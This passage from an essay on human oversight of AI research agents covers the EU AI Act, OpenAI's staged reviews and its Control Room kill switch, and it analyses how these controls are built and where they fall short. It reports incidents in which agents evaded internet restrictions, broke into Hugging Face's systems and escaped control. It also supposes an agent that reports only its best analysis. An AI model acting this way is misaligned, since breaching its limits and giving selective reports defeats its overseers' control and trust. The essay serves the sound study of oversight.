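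Most research agents fall outside Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). As adopted, the Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. It separately exempts research, testing and development of AI systems before they go on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

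A general-purpose coding agent used by a biologist probably doesn't qualify for the first exemption, because its developer did not build it only for science. But Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and writing a research paper is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. Article 14 could apply if a company built the same agent into a regulated product, such as a medical device.

The rule is also not yet binding. *Article 14* takes effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The AIhub essay points out that the EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. For now, a scientist's duty to check an agent's work comes mostly from professional norms and misconduct rules, and the software and the employer determine whether the scientist can stop the agent.

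### Vetoes over a whole research programme

University committees can refuse entire studies involving human participants, animals or hazardous biological material. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* argues that AI may assist these committees but should not make the final decision. People should be in charge, not merely in the loop, so that others can hold them accountable.

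AI companies that automate their own research need similar powers, because their agents work on the next models and can cause harm while doing so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in isolated environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

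*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, OpenAI's central system for halting work already under way. Each research job that uses agents must be linked to an approved safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work is safe enough. The job gets an identification number, which it must send with every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone orders a stop, the job's requests start failing within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room goes down, every request fails.

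This design doesn't rely on the agent or the experiment's code to obey the order. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may continue without new model output. A script the agent had already started could presumably keep running, just as an injection continued after the emergency stop in the chemistry campaign. A monitoring program can also order a stop by itself, which may contain the damage but is not a person's veto.

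The 35 seconds begin when the order arrives, and deciding to give it can take much longer. On September 20, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether to stop it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

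OpenAI already had a rule for such cases. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If the rule applied to this alert, the stop took about five times as long as it should have. Control Room would help with the failed automatic stop, but would save little time if people were still unsure whether to use it.

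OpenAI has reported several uses of its wider vetoes in 2026:

- By July, it had paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how it restored limited access with closer monitoring and more user control.
- It then paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.
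- After the September breach, it stopped work with its most capable models again, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported. This halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.
- It also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", as its head of safety systems put it in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

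These decisions delayed research and releases, so OpenAI's vetoes are more than a formality. But the first three came after something had gone wrong, and only the fourth kept a model from reaching the public. The examples also don't show how strict the reviews are, because we would need to know how many models passed and how many of those should not have. CIOL reports that OpenAI has given no figures on how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

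These controls are also designed to catch dangerous behaviour, not bad science. An agent that stayed offline, ran 100 analyses and reported only the best one would give Control Room no reason to intervene.

### How much should people keep for themselves?

In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) argues that science can do without autonomous agents. Faster discovery improves health only if it serves human values, which people disagree about and cannot easily turn into instructions for a machine. Claims of lower costs often leave out the environmental effects, the people who check the output, and the work that has to be redone. Hosseini also argues that the world already has enough evidence and plans on climate change, and needs policies and conservation more than new data.

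The climate example does not carry over to every field, because a patient with an untreatable disease is waiting for a discovery as well as a policy. Hosseini's alternative, "AI in the loop", is more persuasive. AI would verify and strengthen people's work, instead of people verifying the work of autonomous agents. This fits the evidence that the best AI reviewers find more planted errors than human reviewers did in earlier trials. But people who stay in the lead can still miss errors, as the ChatGPT-assisted teams did in Brodeur and colleagues' trial.

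A middle position is that people should keep the decisive judgements and delegate much of the rest. In *AI agents are 'aeroplanes for the mind'*, Wang (2026) rejects complete automation as the central goal and wants platforms that preserve "creativity, responsibility and surprise". Hosseini, Murad and Resnik suggest that scientists might choose not to fully automate funding and publication decisions, or some entry-level work that trains students. Resnik and colleagues want close oversight for now, but accept that tasks such as molecular screening and carbon dating might become highly automated.

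This division works only if people still know enough to make the judgements left to them. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik warn that delegating work to AI may erode the skills researchers need to verify its output, even as journals and institutions increasingly expect them to verify it. Someone who sees a project only at the end may have the authority to refuse publication without knowing enough to decide whether they should.

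Others would let automated verification replace routine approval. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's coding study, where a classifier caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. OpenAI likewise expects models to do most of its security work soon. When it replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the system would catch unfamiliar attacks, because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring in response to that incident. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

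Replacing human approval with an automated checker seems reasonable for routine checks with a clear answer, such as whether a file exists or a voltage is within limits. Judging whether a study answers its question is much harder to automate. Whoever puts the checker in charge still has to answer for it, because that person is approving in advance everything it lets through. They should test it with planted errors and inspect a sample of what it approves. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each research agent a tracking number, like the serial number on a microscope, so that scientists could connect errors in different papers to the same system. If the same fault appeared in papers from several laboratories, it would be easier to hold the developer responsible and harder to blame each approver separately.
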